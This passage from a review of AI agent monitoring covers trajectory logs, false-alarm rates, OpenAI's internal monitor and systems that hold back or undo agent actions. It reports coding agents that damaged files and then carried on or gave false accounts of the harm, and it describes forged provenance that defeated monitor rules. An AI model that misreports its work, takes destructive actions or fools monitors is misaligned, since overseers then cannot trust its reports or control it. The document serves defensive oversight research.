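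Sun and colleagues also suggest limiting what people can do with the answers by narrowing permissions, restricting tools and isolating environments. This can reduce the need to link people. For example, a confidentiality label saved with Monday's summary would block Tuesday's email even if no one compared the two employees' sessions. But a label works only while the file stays in systems that enforce it, and a provider can't control answers that a customer copies elsewhere in this way.

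## What a check of whole trajectories must be given

A label on Monday's summary would help because it gives Tuesday's check a fact missing from Tuesday's run. The argument about strangers' accounts applies to single runs too. Any monitor that receives the same information about two runs has to treat them alike, even if only one breaks a rule, and a more capable model would not change this. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, write this equality of information as π(H) = π(H′), where H and H′ are the two runs and π selects the part of each that reaches the monitor.

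### A definition of the forbidden outcome

Chen and colleagues define a violation as an effect s that becomes permanent, or visible to outsiders, at a time t when the rules do not allow it:

commit(s, t) ∧ ¬Allowed(s, Cₜ)

Cₜ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. All three can change during a run, for example if the employee cancels the task, so the check has to apply the rules in force when the email goes out.

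Someone still has to define what is allowed. In the running example, where an agent reads a confidential report and emails a summary to a client, the company would have to list its confidential documents, define who is an outsider, and decide whether a paraphrase counts as disclosure. *HarnessAudit*, a testing system described in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), fixes its policy rules and types of violation before a run starts and hides them from the agent. Fixing them in advance also stops a judge from adjusting the definition to fit the result.

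A good definition describes effects rather than commands, because many different commands can delete the same file and one command can have different effects on different machines. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its text and missed what the command would do.

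### A complete record

A log of tool calls can omit the event that matters. For example, a command that builds a program may run scripts that change files elsewhere, but the log contains only the build command. The agent's own account is not a reliable substitute. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. People mostly report bad experiences, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. HarnessAudit collects its evidence from sources the agent cannot alter, including snapshots of the environment before and after the run.

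Other important events happen between calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording each time the software condenses a conversation, merges the agent's memories or restores an earlier state. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent had lost a user's instruction, for example when the software condensed a long session. If the log contained only calls, the agent would appear to have disobeyed the instruction.

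Kekatos and colleagues tested their general rules on three collections of runs and checked how much of the necessary information those runs contained. The table gives the share of runs that contain each item.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
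| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| Structured state before and after a change | None | None | None |
| Whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

The approval figures come from tool names, so the researchers also searched the users' messages. In STAC, this raised the count from six chains to 39 under a strict definition of approval. But only three chains (0.6%) had an approval before the harmful step, where it could have made a difference. AgentDojo's users send only one message, so no search could find approvals there.

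τ-bench simulates customer service. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes a record, and users send 7.08 messages per run on average. A search for words that grant permission found that the user explicitly approved the change beforehand in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), always in reply to a message in which the agent had made no tool call. The search does not establish that each approval covered the exact change that followed, but approvals are common when the user has a chance to give them. τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't test whether a check detects them. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

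They also propose that every event in a record have twelve fields.

| Field | What it makes checkable |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether a consent has expired, or the agent has acted too often in a short time |
| actor | Whether the user, this agent or another agent took the step |
| tool | Whether the agent may use this tool |
| action | Whether the step deletes, pays, sends or changes something |
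| object | Whether an approval covers this particular file or record |
| recipient | Whether the payee or addressee is already known |
| source | Where a value, such as an account number, came from |
| approval_id | Which approval, if any, permits the step |
| session_id | Whether a contact was known before the session began |
| state_before | Whether the circumstances permitted the step |
| state_after | What the step changed |
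| trust_domain | Whether a value came from a trusted system or from text an outsider could write |

The three collections record tools and actions, and some objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, both states and the trust domain. To show what timestamps would add, the researchers wrote their own logs and a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

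None of the twelve fields holds a confidentiality label. In the running example, the company would have to add one, or use the source field to look up the document in its own list of confidential files.

Nobody can yet measure how complete a record is. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey of 71 works on provenance, found no agreed definition of completeness, and what a record leaves out is hard to count. The survey suggests running agents in a test environment that records everything, then comparing an ordinary record with the full one. None of the 25 benchmark entries it lists tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results to memory, final actions and repair.

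### A trustworthy record

If a checker treats all the text it reads as true, an outsider who can add text to the agent's material can forge a value's provenance. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, such forgeries defeated their rule about known payees in 94% of the runs it had flagged, and their rule about known email contacts in 99%.

Their repair ties each value to a request. The software keeps track of the agent's lookups and accepts a payee as known only if the account number arrives in the answer to one of them. Text that looks like a tool's reply does not count if it matches no lookup. With this change, none of the tested forgeries worked, and the rules caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as before. The repair does not protect against someone who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers. Its benefit shows only when somebody tampers with a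 record, so the safe and unsafe versions would score the same on a test without forgeries.

The researchers propose three more conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the recordings lack the necessary fields. By the same principle, the checker in the running example should take the report's label from the company's document system, not from a line in the report that calls it public.

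*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes three origins for a recorded link between events. The software can record a link directly, such as the agent's call to the email tool. A person or a model can infer one afterwards, such as the judgment that a report influenced the email. Or the agent can declare one itself, which is the weakest kind of evidence. More detailed logging does not turn an inference into a direct record. To establish influence, somebody has to rerun the step without the suspected source or track information flow during the run. The survey therefore recommends funding the ability to replay runs before funding more detailed logs.

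The person who reads a record may also distrust the company that kept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for companies that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident, so that later changes leave a trace. The provenance survey found no such guarantee in the system descriptions it reviewed. A cryptographic commitment to only the events, their links and their order might reveal deletions without exposing anyone's messages. But an untampered record can still contain a wrong inference, for example that the email drew on the press release and not on the confidential report.

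A fuller record is also more dangerous if it leaks, because it may contain private documents, passwords and the agent's memories of its users. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists setting rules for access and retention among the unsolved problems. Another is that commercial model providers hide some of the state an auditor would need to check.

### Few enough false alarms

Suppose that one run in 1,000 is an attack, and a company uses Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules, which caught 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In a million runs, the numbers would be:

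- 1,000 attacks × 0.701 = 701 real alarms
- 999,000 harmless runs × 0.293 = 292,707 false alarms

About one alarm in 420 would be real. If a person needed two minutes to review each alarm, finding one attack would take 14 hours.

Better detection would barely change this. A monitor that caught every attack but flagged just as many harmless runs as before would still raise about 293 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.07% of harmless runs. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.07%, a company would need to test about 4,300 harmless runs, compared with the 123 in the GPT-4o test, even if none of them raised an alarm.

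Several monitors can help if they make different mistakes. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reply from the company's side explains that the company checks every trajectory several times with different models. Suppose three monitors each had the rates above, made independent errors, and raised an alarm only when all three flagged a run. Together they would flag 2.5% of harmless runs, and one alarm in 74 would be real, but they would catch only 34% of attacks. Models often make similar mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

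Rates per action can be misleading in a different way. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions sounds excellent. But if its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 500 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. In a run of eight actions, it is only 0.8%. To keep false alarms to 10% of the long runs, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 4,700. Real errors tend to cluster, because a file that triggers one false alarm may trigger several. Clustering would reduce the share of runs affected, but those runs would have more alarms each.

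### Time to intervene

AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents it uses internally. The system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts staff to possible problems. It examined tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. A client could read an email before the review takes place. In the long term, OpenAI plans to check actions before they run.

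A slow check can still prevent harm if the software holds back the action until the check finishes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the software can delay or undo them. In its main example, an agent books a trip and then sends a confirmation email.

| Kind of action | Example | When it takes effect | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a refundable flight | At once | The software cancels the booking |
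| Bufferable | Writing a local file | At the end | The software discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending the confirmation | At the end | The software never sends the email |

While the email waits, the agent receives a notice that it is in the queue and can carry on with other work.

The researchers tested Atomix on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for reasons such as a tool failure or the agent's use of outdated information. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 valid emails in a matching test. A system that acted first and tried to repair the damage later sent 80% of the invalid emails. Two older methods also stopped all the invalid emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, 60% of the invalid emails were sent, so each tool must be labelled correctly.

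Atomix lets another check refuse an email just before release, but does not itself judge whether the email is harmful. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If the first email goes out and the second fails, Atomix can only report what happened.

Cordon checks the whole task. It makes local changes in a temporary copy of the files, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results each message draws on. When the task is ready, it checks all of this together, then releases or discards everything. Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. Cordon stopped all of them before any harm took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected five more too late. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it handles other risks.

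With every request approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds under Cordon instead of 25.55 seconds, an increase of about 23%. That includes the wait for approval, which was evidently short. An employee in a meeting would take much longer to answer. Discarding local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Cordon's guarantees cover only tools whose effects it can observe and intercept.

Holding back an agent's changes to files adds little delay. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and the user could still accept or reject the changes in the other three. Without it, the agent avoided the damage in only one task.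 The projects were tiny, which made unexpected changes easier to notice. Reading and writing files took about as long as usual, and accepting more than 100,000 changed files at the end of a large job added 3.5 seconds.

### Undoing what has already happened

The software can try to reverse an action that has already taken effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always restore an agent's own context to an earlier point, but can restore the outside world only in part. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the cases they studied with known outcomes involved a loss that nobody could fully recover.

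Undoing an action is itself a new action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that it needs its own permissions and can fail. *POLAR* (2026) therefore works out the recovery steps before the original action runs, so a person can inspect them before giving approval. The software must also record what it will need to reverse the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that the ability to roll back was the rarest it examined, and that the ability to undo outside effects was rarer still.

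A company should treat sharing a secret as irreversible, even when the tool has an "unshare" button, because nobody can take back a report once a client has read it. *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before each destructive action but acknowledges that sent emails cannot be taken back either, and it recommends that a person approve irreversible actions outside the system.

In the running example, an outbox would hold the email until the agent had finished. The check would then cover the file read, the summary and the client's address together, and it could block the email if the company had labelled the report. A check that took a few seconds would hardly delay an ordinary message. One that took half an hour would also stop the leak, but it might hold up a harmless update until after the meeting the employee wanted it for.
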